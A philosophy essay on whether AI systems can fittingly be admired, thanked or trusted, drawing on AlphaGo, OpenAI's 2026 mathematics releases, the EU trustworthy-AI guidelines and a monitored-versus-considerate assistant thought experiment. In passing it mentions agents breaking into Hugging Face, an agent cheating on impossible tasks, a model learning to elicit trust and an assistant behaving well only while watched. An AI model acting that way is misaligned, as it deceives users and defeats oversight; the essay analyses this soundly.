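In *Ideals and Idols*, Antti Kauppinen distinguishes admiring an agent from admiring a feature. As a graduate student, he watched the philosopher Martha Nussbaum answer a hostile question with six clear reasons, and he went back to work with new energy. He admired Nussbaum herself, whereas he can admire a capybara's shiny fur without admiring the capybara. He thinks awe at a sunset or a butterfly is a different emotion from his admiration for Nussbaum, because we don't see the object of our awe as responsible for anything or want to emulate it; mostly, we tell other people to look.

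On Kauppinen's account, to admire someone is to see her life as full of praiseworthy achievements, which she owes largely to living up to a worthwhile ideal. She must also live up to it notably better than most people, or than her admirer, and her commitments and character traits must explain why she does excellent things. Kauppinen imagines discovering that Bruce Springsteen felt no compassion when he wrote a moving song about a police shooting, and was only manipulating his audience for money. The song would sound the same, but there would be little to admire in how he came to perform it.

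AlphaGo's wins may count as praiseworthy achievements by the standards of Go. But AlphaGo didn't win out of commitment to the game, since it neither chose Go nor kept at it when it could have done something else. Its move in the second game can merit admiration in the way the capybara's fur does, but on Kauppinen's account, AlphaGo doesn't merit the kind of admiration he feels for Nussbaum.

The comparison with fur is imperfect, because AlphaGo's ability produced the move, whereas the capybara did nothing to make its fur shine. *Creativity Reconsidered* suggests that we can approve of what a creative AI system does, and recognise that its own ability was the cause, without thinking that it deserves praise.

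AlphaGo might be admirable on other accounts of admiration. Keller (2021), in *On the fittingness of agential evaluations*, responds to the objection that admiration never fits because everybody has flaws. He argues that we can admire someone as a tennis player without admiring her as an academic or as a person overall, and he counts skills among the things we admire people for. So perhaps AlphaGo could be admirable as a Go player and in no other way.

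Kauppinen agrees that someone can be admirable from one point of view and not from another. The German general Erwin Rommel merits admiration as a commander but not morally, because he fought for a terrible cause. But Kauppinen thinks even a commander is admirable only if he has traits and commitments that explain his success.

Karlan's violinist walks on stage with all the skill of a virtuoso but has never committed himself to anything, so his case helps us decide whether admiration depends on skill or commitment. His playing would amaze us, but it would be odd to look up to him until he had done something with his talent, such as practising for years or turning down easy money to play music he believed in. So Kauppinen seems right that admiring a player takes more than skill, and AlphaGo is in the same position as the violinist. Agents built on language models are harder to judge because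 training may give them something like a character, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face gave little reason to admire that character.

### The mathematics of 2026

A proof is even easier to separate from its author than a Go move, because people can check it without knowing who wrote it. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company announced an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The conjecture is about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI followed this with ten results on other long-standing problems.

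On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the remaining results may contain errors. The independent mathematicians it consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

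Errors appeared quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

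Suppose a mathematician spent the evening of 6 October admiring one of the three papers as an ingenious proof. If she had read it carefully and the steps looked sound, she may have had good evidence for her admiration. But her admiration wasn't fitting, because the paper didn't prove what it claimed to. Admiration for a result that Lean has checked is safer, although people still have to judge whether the result's assumptions are reasonable and whether it matters.

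Even a correct proof may not merit much admiration. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician told a colleague he found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Mathematicians admire proofs partly for showing why something is true, which a proof can't do if experts can't follow it. It may still be remarkable that a machine settled the question, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

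Admiring the model's ability takes more evidence than admiring one of its proofs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those failures don't make any single proof worse, but they are evidence of the model's ability, just as an archer's misses are evidence of her skill even though they don't make her bull's-eye any less accurate.

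It also matters where the problems came from. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. Solving problems that had defeated experts for decades would be more impressive than answering questions nobody had asked. But good mathematicians also deserve admiration for asking new questions.

### Whose result it is

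In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, had marked the problems "open" because he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but the people who wrote them deserved the credit for solving the problems.

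More recent cases are harder to settle because people and models have worked on the same proof. In February 2026, OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The rules disallow human mathematical input, but experts gave OpenAI's models some feedback. OpenAI described a clearer division of labour for the ten results it announced later in the year. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the model found the arguments and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. If that is accurate, the people's role was something like editing, which doesn't usually earn credit for a theorem.

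The most serious dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. In September, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved a case of it in about 88 hours, with another 17 hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denies the allegations.

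A computer can check that each step of the proof follows from the ones before, but it can't establish who first thought of the step. If the two mathematicians were right, the proof would be just as admirable, but they would deserve more of the credit and the model less. If they were wrong, it would still be hard to say how much the proof depended on the human mathematics the model had learned from.

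Human mathematicians also borrow ideas all the time, but they are supposed to credit the people they borrow from. In June 2026, a group of mathematicians including Terence Tao and Peter Scholze published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one risk the declaration lists is that models will produce results without citing the human work they build on. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the October manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better.

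Citations don't show how a result came about, however. When human co-authors disagree about credit, they can compare notes and drafts. Only OpenAI has the full record of what its model received and did, and it hasn't published the prompts behind the October results. Outsiders who want to admire the right party have to rely heavily on the company's account.

### How admiration compares with trust

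Admiring an AI system's proof requires much less of the system than trusting it in Jones's sense, because the proof only has to be good, and its quality doesn't depend on who reads it. A mathematician can therefore admire a proof that Lean has checked without trusting the model that found it. But if she builds three years of work on one of the unchecked results, she may need more than admiration, because she is relying on the model to have got it right and perhaps also to have flagged any step in which it had low confidence.

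Admiring an agent differs from trusting one because the admired agent has to be exceptional. A conscientious but ordinary GP merits her patients' trust, while a brilliant painter who never repays his debts merits admiration as a painter but no trust with money. Neither attitude is simply more demanding than the other. Agential admiration requires excellence that comes from someone's commitments, but the person needn't take any notice of her admirers. Trust in Jones's sense requires the person to be competent and to respond to whoever is counting on her, but she doesn't have to excel.

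An AI system might one day merit Jones's kind of trust without meriting admiration. For example, a modest assistant might recognise when its users depend on it and tell them when it can't do a job. On Simion and Kelp's account, even a robot vacuum cleaner can merit trust, although few people would admire one.

### Respecting, trusting and thanking an AI teacher

Schools expect pupils to have several of these attitudes toward the same teacher. In the unpublished conference paper *How to Treat AI Teachers Virtuously*, Um (2025) asks whether pupils should respect, thank and trust an AI teacher as they would a human one.

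Um distinguishes being grateful that something is so from being grateful to someone. A person can be grateful that the weather is fine without being grateful to anyone, but her gratitude to her mother for raising her is a response to her mother's care. A pupil can be grateful that an AI teacher has helped her understand fractions, but being grateful to it fits only if it can care about her, which Um thinks it can't. Kauppinen classes gratitude as a response to a particular act, so a single kindness from an otherwise unremarkable person can merit it. In that respect, gratitude requires less than admiration does. But Keller describes gratitude as a response to acts of goodwill, and an AI teacher without goodwill performs none. The pupil may have reason to thank the people who built or chose the AI teacher, if they did so to help her.

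Trust divides in a similar way. Pupils can rely on an AI teacher to mark their work consistently and give accurate information, provided that it does. Um reserves personal trust for beings who can choose freely and could therefore betray it. Jones's test is whether the one trusted treats the other's dependence as a reason to act. A pupil who is lost may stop asking questions, and she counts on her teacher to notice. An AI teacher might detect her silence and go back over the lesson, but, as with the retinal program's tick-box, one such response wouldn't show that it treated her dependence as a reason.

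Respect is the hardest of the three, because there are good reasons to encourage it whether or not the AI teacher merits it. Um suggests that being polite to the machine may help pupils form respectful habits and keep the classroom civil. These benefits are the wrong kind of reason to think that respect is fitting. Um also sees a danger in relying on them, since children who learn to respect an AI teacher just for practice may become worse at telling who deserves respect.

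Schools could avoid much of this danger by asking for good manners without trying to shape the attitude behind them. A child can practise saying "please" and "thank you" to a doll without anyone telling her that the doll has earned her courtesy.

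## The European guidelines on trustworthy AI

The European Union has wanted people to trust AI partly because of the effects of that trust, and not only because AI merits it. In April 2019, 52 experts chosen by the European Commission presented ethics guidelines, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system should be lawful, ethical, and robust both technically and socially.

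The experts divided this into seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system. It must be safe, protect personal data, treat people fairly and be open enough for them to understand its decisions. It should also benefit society and the environment, and somebody must be accountable for what it does. At the insurance company, the clerk would have to be able to overrule the claims program, customers would have to be able to find out why it rejected a claim, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* reports that the guidelines strongly influenced how others later defined and measured trustworthiness in AI.

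### Why the experts wanted people to trust AI

Most of these requirements affect whether a system merits trust. Simion and Kelp would count fairness towards a claims program's trustworthiness, for example, if the program needs it to fulfil its function. Accountability, however, applies to the people who make and use a program, because the program itself can't be accountable for anything.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) also gave a commercial reason for taking ethics seriously: users would then trust AI and more people would adopt it. Laux and colleagues, whom Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues quote in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, call this purpose strategic, because if people trust AI they will use it more, and Europe will get the economic and social benefits.

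This is a good reason to build AI that merits trust, because if customers can tell good systems from bad ones, a company that wants customers has to make good ones. But it is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that any particular system merits trust. Suppose a health ministry discovers that patients accept a diagnostic program if it carries a blue seal, whether or not anyone has tested it. The ministry could increase the use of AI just by printing more seals, but to ensure that patients' trust was fitting, it would have to test the programs.

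### Metzinger's objection

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the expert group. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also as the best text in the world on the subject. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

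Metzinger gives little argument for this claim, but Hatherley and others have argued for it, and Simion and Kelp have argued against it. Taken literally, it also rules out trustworthy corporations and governments, which aren't humans either. Metzinger worries about untrustworthy ones in his next sentence. He presumably means that organisations can be trustworthy because humans run them.

He worries that good, robust AI would make such an organisation better at behaving unethically. A face-recognition program that works equally well on everybody, for example, would help a repressive government identify everyone at a protest. The guidelines also require AI to be lawful and ethical, but whether a program is used ethically depends on its owner, who may change his mind after buying it. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, made a similar point about the Commission's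 later plans for regulation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they warned that governments and companies could misuse systems that were robust, reliable and largely transparent.

Metzinger also accused the industry of "ethics washing". AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains that he means companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. He called trustworthy AI a marketing story that industry had invented. Even if industry did invent the phrase, that doesn't make it nonsense, since a company can advertise a good product for selfish reasons.

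He doesn't object to selling technology on its ethical merits. In a 2021 interview with the German higher-education magazine Forschung & Lehre, he said Europe's basic idea was exactly right. He said Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, and ethically trustworthy products might help it catch up. This is consistent with his objection if a "trustworthy product" is one that comes from people we can trust.

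The philosopher Mark Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, also worries that people will hold machines responsible for things only humans can answer for, but he expects people to keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI".

### Trust that is justified but not fitting

Even if no AI system merits trust, people might still be justified in trusting one. Jones's distinction between fitting and justified trust allows for this. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she suggests that trusting someone could be justified by evidence that he is trustworthy, an expectation that trusting him will make him so, or some other good reason.

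Suppose a program controls a diabetic man's insulin pump. Worrying about the program keeps him awake, and the stress raises his blood sugar. He would be healthier if he trusted it. If the program is reasonably safe, that benefit may justify his trust even if the program doesn't merit it.

The economic benefits of adoption are a weaker justification, because most of them go to people other than those asked to trust the AI. If a hospital asks a patient to trust a new program so that European companies can compete with American ones, she bears the risk of a wrong diagnosis and the companies receive most of the profit. She might agree to this, as people agree to join medical trials, but the hospital would have to tell her about the risk first.

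It is also doubtful that anyone can trust a program for the sake of such benefits. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi holds that fully trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it. Learning that a belief would be good for the economy doesn't make most of us believe it. On Hieronymi's view, the benefits of adoption could persuade a patient to use the program, but they couldn't directly make her trust it. A government that also wanted her trust would have to give her evidence or influence her in some other way, such as by printing blue seals.

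### Trusting a machine to make it better

Therapeutic trust, like that of the parents who lend their son the car, is the clearest case of trust that might be justified without being fitting. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, imagines someone who goes away for the weekend and leaves her 16-year-old nephew, instead of a reliable friend, in charge of her house, pets and plants. She hopes the responsibility will make him more trustworthy.

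Hieronymi thinks this isn't full trust, since the nephew could fairly complain, "But you don't really trust me." Carter answers that he could just as fairly thank his aunt for trusting him despite her doubts. Karen Frost-Arnold includes therapeutic trust by defining trust as accepting, for the purpose of making plans, that someone will do what they are trusted to do. Carter objects that parents who lend a teenager the car may plan for an accident by buying extra insurance and still trust him.

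Jones earlier proposed that people who trust therapeutically think the other person ought to come through, rather than being optimistic that he will. Carter's counterexample is a chief executive who gives a junior employee far too much responsibility because he hopes it will lead to a romance. He knows she can't reasonably be expected to manage it, so he doesn't think she ought to. The example is less convincing than the one about insurance, because he seems to want her to trust him more than he wants her to become trustworthy.

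Whichever account is right, therapeutic trust makes sense only if being trusted can change the one who is trusted. Jones argues that people can change in this way because we feel moved to respond when someone depends on us, and we may become more competent and responsive when others treat us as if we already are. Trust cannot change the retinal program, which grades photographs the same way whether or not the clinic trusts it.

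AI systems can improve with use, because developers can retrain them on the mistakes that users report. But this improvement comes from the corrections, and trust may lead to fewer of them. A clinic that checks every photograph will find more mistakes than one that has stopped checking. With teenagers, trust often helps them improve. If parents followed their son in a second car when he drove, he would learn less about being responsible.

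A language model is a more promising candidate, because a user can tell it that she is counting on it. It may then respond more carefully for the rest of the conversation, although it may be reacting only to her words. The next conversation starts afresh unless the system stores what she said or its developers train on it. If the developers reward the model when users express trust, it may learn to get users to trust it instead of becoming more trustworthy.

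Jones thinks most of us are "almost trustworthy" in many areas of life. We treat other people's dependence as a reason to act, but we often let other concerns outweigh it. The teenager is probably like this, so his parents' trust can strengthen a motive he already has. If an AI agent became more careful and stayed that way because people were counting on it, and not because a scorer rewarded it, that would be good evidence that it was almost trustworthy too. Without such evidence, we have little reason to think therapeutic trust would work on it.

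Therapeutic trust might work better on the people who build AI. A regulator could let a company test its own products, hoping it will live up to the responsibility, and keep the power to fine it if it doesn't. But while the parents are mainly risking their own car, though other drivers share the danger, the regulator would mainly be risking the safety of the company's customers.

### Trusting the network around a system

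Many writers conclude that trust in AI should be trust in the people and institutions around it. In an example Freiman takes from Gloria Origgi, a woman who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Freiman distinguishes two versions of this view. On the strong version, we can trust only people and institutions. On the weak version, we can also trust the technology, but doing so involves trusting the people behind it.

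Caltagirone and colleagues attribute trustworthiness to a whole network in which people play a fundamental part, not just to the AI system. Rieder, Simon and Wong, whose work Freiman surveys, go further. They say that safe and reliable products are not enough, and that we should ultimately trust only the democratic and political culture around them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats the assistant and its developer as separate things to trust, and proposes that regulators and civil society groups act as custodians of the public's trust.

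A network can fail someone even when each of its members does what it is supposed to do. In the earlier example, a patient's retinal photograph shows a dark patch that could be a tumour. The developer promised and delivered a program that detects retinopathy. The clinic bought an approved program, and the regulator checked that it detects what the developer claims. The patient was counting on all of them to protect her sight, but none of them was responsible for looking for anything other than retinopathy.

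*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that people in her position depend on the AI system, its provider and the organisation that uses it. Saying that she trusts each of them with something different would be more accurate than saying that she trusts a network. She might trust the developer to report its tests honestly and the clinic to know what the program can't detect. Jones's definition can apply to a clinic or a company if groups can respond to someone's dependence. It is harder to apply to a network, which can't make decisions as a whole.

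### AI in institutions

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more precise version of the institutional view. They object that existing accounts either restrict trustworthiness to full agents, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, or reduce it to reliability. They want an account that avoids both problems and explains why fairness, accountability and transparency belong on lists like the Commission's.

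They first describe an AI system as spread out and embedded in an institution, so the claims program is only part of the system. They then argue that a system can be trustworthy or untrustworthy only if it informs decisions about whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. The claims program meets this condition because it informs decisions about whether a customer qualifies for a payment, but a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't, so it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

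A system of the right sort is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts about the decision, and provides public evidence of both. Suppose a customer sends in her claim a week late because she was in hospital. The program may reject it automatically, but if a clerk with the authority to do so takes the hospital stay into account, the system as a whole has responded to it. Public evidence matters because trustworthiness is of little use to people who need someone to trust if they cannot recognise it. This requirement resembles Jones's idea of "rich" trustworthiness, which requires people to show others what they can be counted on for.

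This account explains why the customer might fittingly trust the claims office, but it does so partly by changing what "AI" refers to. If the company dismissed the clerk and kept the same program, the system might no longer be trustworthy, because much of what merited the customer's trust was the clerk's judgement and the rule that allowed her to use it.

The restriction to decisions about who qualifies for what also leaves out some of the systems that people most need to assess. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't making such decisions, so on this account they were neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Yet someone about to give a similar agent a week's unsupervised work would want to know whether to trust it. Purves and colleagues could reply that that person should ask whether the agent is reliable and whether its developer is trustworthy.

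That answer seems sufficient for the retinal program. The program can't respond to the patient's dependence, so she can only trust, in Jones's sense, the people and institutions around it. For an agent that might respond to dependence, the answer leaves open whether the agent itself can be trusted. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly and warns customers that it cheats when a task is impossible. The developer has behaved in a trustworthy way, and its warning is a good reason not to trust the agent. Likewise, a good hospital can employ a bad surgeon, so telling a patient that the hospital is excellent doesn't answer her question about the surgeon.

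### What the AI Act adds

The 2019 guidelines weren't binding, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to them in its preamble. The Act's first article combines the same two reasons, to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect people's health, safety and rights.

The Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Stricter duties apply to systems for "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets credit and pricing health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

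The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. When they apply, the Act will let developers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, so developers will often declare their own systems compliant.

A company that obeys the Act only because it fears a fine isn't trustworthy in Jones's sense. Its customers can rely on it only as Baier's shoppers relied on one another once there were guards in the shop. But the Act could help companies that are almost trustworthy. An insurer may want to test its risk program properly but fear losing business to a rival that saves money by skipping the tests. If the law makes both companies test, the insurer no longer has to choose between its customers and its profits. Jones expects people to become more trustworthy when institutions reduce such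 conflicts, and she adds that certification boards and watchdogs can show the public who is competent.

The delay is weak evidence about the regulators' motives, because they may have wanted to give companies time to comply properly. It matters more for judging their competence, which Jones's definition also requires. If a health insurer raises a customer's premium this year because of a program's score, she can't yet use the high-risk rules to challenge the increase, and the authorities have had no chance to show her that they can enforce those rules.

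## Whether fittingness is only another kind of accuracy

Two women work in different offices, and each has an AI assistant that keeps her diary and answers her colleagues' questions. Over a year, each woman tells her assistant 100 things she doesn't want her colleagues to know, such as a hospital appointment or an interview for another job. Each assistant keeps 98 of these secrets and reveals the other two by mistake.

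The considerate assistant keeps secrets because it treats the woman's reliance on it as a compelling reason to do so. The watched assistant keeps them because a monitoring program reads its replies and reports any leak. Both offices run the same monitoring program, so the two records look alike. Nobody has shown that any real system resembles the considerate assistant, but suppose one did.

Each woman is 98% confident that her assistant will keep the next secret, so both are perfectly calibrated. If they base their confidence on the record, it is also warranted in the computer scientists' sense, because it would fall if the assistant started to leak secrets. Yet on Jones's account only the considerate assistant merits trust. The watched one is like the friend who phones at six out of fear of the brother. If Jones is right, trust can be both calibrated and warranted without being fitting.

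### Counting more situations

A defender of calibration can answer that the 98% success rate covers only the situations that have come up so far. Suppose that without the monitoring program, the considerate assistant would still keep 98 secrets in 100, but the watched one would keep only 20. If the program breaks down for a tenth of next year, the watched assistant's success rate will be 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 20 = 90.2%, while the considerate one's will still be 98%. A woman who expects 98% from the watched assistant whether or not the program is running is badly calibrated after all. She needs one estimate for when it is running, another for when it isn't, and perhaps a third for secrets that the program is too crude to recognise.

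On this view, an assistant's motives matter because they produce a pattern of behaviour across many situations, and trust is fitting when a person's estimates match that pattern. The same reply worked for the two claims programs with identical records. It also accounts for most of the mistakes the owner of the watched assistant is likely to make.

But the reply changes what her confidence has to match. Calibration compares confidence with a record of successes, and if the program never breaks down, there will be no record of what the assistant does without it. Her estimate for that situation is accurate only if it matches how the assistant is disposed to behave. A defender of calibration may accept this, since an accurate estimate of a disposition is still accurate.

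A greater difficulty is that people can accurately predict the behaviour of someone who doesn't merit trust. A detective may know exactly when a con artist will lie. So we need to know which pattern of behaviour merits trust, as well as how an assistant behaves in each situation. That pattern isn't simply keeping every secret. If the woman collapses at her desk and a paramedic asks what medicines she takes, a trustworthy assistant will tell him, and one that refused would merit less trust even though it kept more secrets.

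Roughly, we want the assistant to keep secrets unless there is a good enough reason to reveal them, and we can't determine from a success rate which reasons are good enough. A defender of calibration could list the situations in which the assistant should reveal a secret, but would first have to decide what the woman is entitled to count on.

### When the assistants match in every situation

Suppose the two assistants would do exactly the same thing in every situation. If the watched assistant would keep a secret even when it knew that nobody was monitoring it or ever would, it is hard to see what we mean by saying that it keeps secrets because it is watched. Jones's test for fear is whether someone still does what they were trusted to do once the threat has gone. This assistant would pass, so in this version the two assistants no longer differ.

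A more awkward version keeps the difference in motive. The developers leave the watched assistant as it was but add a second program that takes over only when the monitoring stops, and answers as the considerate assistant would. The combined system now behaves like the considerate assistant in every situation, but on an ordinary day, with the monitoring running, the watched assistant still keeps quiet only to avoid a report.

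To match the considerate assistant everywhere, the second program would have to recognise when the woman was counting on it, even in situations nobody had foreseen, and weigh that against other considerations, such as the paramedic's need to know. It would then do most of what Jones's definition requires. So the developers could get a complete match only by building something like a considerate assistant and keeping it in reserve. The woman might fittingly trust the system as a whole, even though the part she deals with most days doesn't respond to her reliance on it.

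The remaining fact is why the assistant kept a secret on a particular day, and she could be wrong about that even if all her predictions were right. If she felt grateful for its consideration on a day when it kept the secret for some other reason, her gratitude wouldn't fit.

Whether this fact also affects her trust depends on what she trusts the assistant to do. If she only wants her colleagues not to find out, it needn't matter to her. But most of us would think less of a friendship if we learned that the friend had kept our secrets only to avoid trouble, even if a hidden loyalty would have kept them silent otherwise. So motive can matter to trust even when the predicted behavior is the same, but it matters much less for an office assistant than for a friend.

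### Accuracy about trustworthiness

Many philosophers of emotion think fittingness is a kind of accuracy, though not accuracy about success rates. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, describes and rejects this view. Fear of a dog is about the dog, but it is also about danger, the property that all the things we fear are supposed to share. On the view he rejects, fear represents the dog as dangerous, much as a belief would, and it fits precisely because the dog is dangerous.

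If trust works in the same way, each woman's trust represents her assistant as trustworthy. That is accurate for the considerate assistant and inaccurate for the watched one, although both women are right about the 98% success rate. Fitting trust would then be accurate about the assistant's trustworthiness rather than about how often it succeeds.

Calibration differs from fittingness even when the estimates are about trustworthiness. Suppose a woman uses ten assistants and thinks each is 70% likely to be considerate. If seven of them are, her estimates are perfectly calibrated. But if she trusts all ten, her trust in the three inconsiderate ones isn't fitting. This can happen because calibration measures how well a whole set of estimates matches the facts, while fittingness has to be judged separately for each person's attitude to each assistant.

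The representational view may suit trust even better than it suits fear. Carter reports in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that some philosophers think trusting someone is believing that she is trustworthy. If they are right, trust represents its object, and it fits when the belief is true. If trust is more like an emotion, we also have to ask whether emotions represent anything. Pál-Wallin suggests that trust may be one of Strawson's reactive attitudes without being an emotion.

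### Objections to the representational view

A person who is afraid of a bear must already have seen it, remembered it or thought of it. Pál-Wallin argues that this perception, memory or thought can by itself represent the bear as dangerous. The person's fear could then be a response to a danger they have already recognised, and we wouldn't need to suppose that the fear also represents the danger.

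Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, likewise argue that defenders of the view that emotions represent values must show that we need such representations to explain what emotions do. They use perception to show how difficult this is. If the critics are right, a woman might first judge that her AI assistant is considerate and then trust it in response. Her judgement would be accurate or inaccurate, but her trust would be a separate response to that judgement.

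Pál-Wallin also argues that even if emotions represent things, accuracy is at most a necessary condition for fit. An emotion has several parts, and he thinks it is a mistake to assess the whole by a standard that applies to only one. Fear, for example, usually involves an urge to get away, and that urge may not be appropriate even if the fear represents the danger accurately.

He agrees with the philosopher Hichem Naar that fittingness is a normative relation over and above representation. On this view, an object that merits an attitude supports having that attitude, as well as matching it. One reason to think so is that actions can be merited too. A brave rescue may merit a reward as well as admiration, but a reward doesn't represent the rescue as anything.

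Accuracy also seems unable to explain why we owe some fitting attitudes and not others. A man who feels no gratitude to the stranger who pulled his son out of a river has failed in some way, but nobody has to admire every admirable athlete. Trust seems closer to admiration. The considerate assistant merits the woman's trust, but she makes no mistake if she keeps her secrets to herself. A defender of the representational view could reply that accuracy determines whether gratitude fits, while whether we owe it is a moral question. That reply seems sound, since we already had to separate fit from moral duty in the case of the widowed parent. The point about rewards is harder to answer, unless "merit" means one thing for actions and another for attitudes.

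A further objection to the representational view is that it conflicts with fitting-attitude theories of value. On the representational view, admiration fits someone because she is admirable, while on fitting-attitude theories she is admirable because admiration fits her. Pál-Wallin points out that nobody can consistently hold both explanations, and he prefers the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common sense seems to favour the first, since it is natural to say that we ought to value a thing because it is valuable.

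For trust, the conflict depends on how we define trustworthiness. If being trustworthy just means meriting trust, then the considerate assistant's trustworthiness can't explain why trust fits it. But Jones's definition doesn't mention merit, so an attitude could accurately represent the property she describes. We would still need to explain why that property merits trust and the watched assistant's fear of a report doesn't. Her view of the purpose of the concept of trustworthiness offers one explanation.

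In Pál-Wallin's own view, emotions express what a person cares about, so whether an emotion fits depends partly on the person. Fear fits someone facing an angry bear if she still wants to live. This view might explain why people disagree about trusting machines. A woman who cares only about keeping her illness private might fittingly trust the watched assistant, while one who wants consideration might not. But the view also implies that whether an assistant merits trust depends less on the assistant than we usually suppose. The first woman has no complaint about the assistant, but it seems more natural to say that she needs trust less than to say that the assistant merits it more.

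### Fittingness as basic

If fittingness isn't accuracy, we might try to explain it in terms of reasons. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, start from the theory that to be good is to be fitting to value. Many philosophers add that it is fitting to value something when there is sufficient reason to value it. But then a demon who will destroy the world unless everyone values him would count as good, because his threat seems to give everyone sufficient reason to value him.

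Philosophers who take reasons as basic can say that the demon's threat is only a reason to want to value him. McHugh and Way reply that these philosophers can't explain why. All they say about a reason is that it counts in favour of something, and the threat does seem to count in favour of valuing the demon.

Alternatively, they can say that only reasons of the right kind make something good. But the obvious way to identify those reasons is as the ones that show the thing is good, which makes the explanation circular. McHugh and Way find that other ways of identifying them either face counterexamples or also rely on the idea of value.

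They propose to reverse the order, taking fittingness as basic and explaining both value and reasons in terms of it. We can then say that the demon's threat doesn't make it fitting to value him, without first sorting reasons into kinds.

If fittingness is basic, no more general rule about norms or values will explain why trust fits the considerate assistant, and we have to look at what trust is and what it responds to. But McHugh and Way claim only that fittingness is basic among norms and values, and they leave open whether it reduces to something descriptive. A defender of calibration could therefore accept their argument and still look for a descriptive fact that fittingness consists in, though the example of the two assistants shows that this fact can't be a success rate of 98%.

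Accuracy might be one kind of fittingness. In *Fittingness*, Howard and Rowland count believing a credible proposition as a fitting response, like admiring an admirable effort or desiring a desirable outcome. But a credible proposition can be false, so by this standard even a belief can be fitting without being accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whether a proposition is credible depends on a person's point of view, whereas someone can be blameworthy without anybody knowing it. Trustworthiness seems more like blameworthiness, because misleading evidence can't make the watched assistant trustworthy.

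### Trust as an attempt

Accuracy is a standard for states that describe the world, but trusting someone is also trying to get something done. Carter therefore assesses trust as an attempt. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, a lender trusts a borrower to repay a loan. If the borrower tries to cheat but accidentally sends the money to the right account, the lender's reliance succeeds but her trust doesn't. Her trust also fails if the borrower is trustworthy but can't pay because of bad luck.

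Carter adds a subtler case in which a trustworthy borrower does repay, but only because somebody threatens him. Carter thinks the lender's trust is still unsuccessful, because in trusting the borrower she aims for him to repay because he is trustworthy.

By this standard, the owner of the watched assistant gets what she relied on 98 times, but her trust never succeeds. The trust of the considerate assistant's owner usually does. But suppose that one day her assistant is about to give away a secret by mistake, and the monitoring program blocks the reply. The assistant merits her trust and the secret is safe, but her trust doesn't succeed that day, like the lender's.

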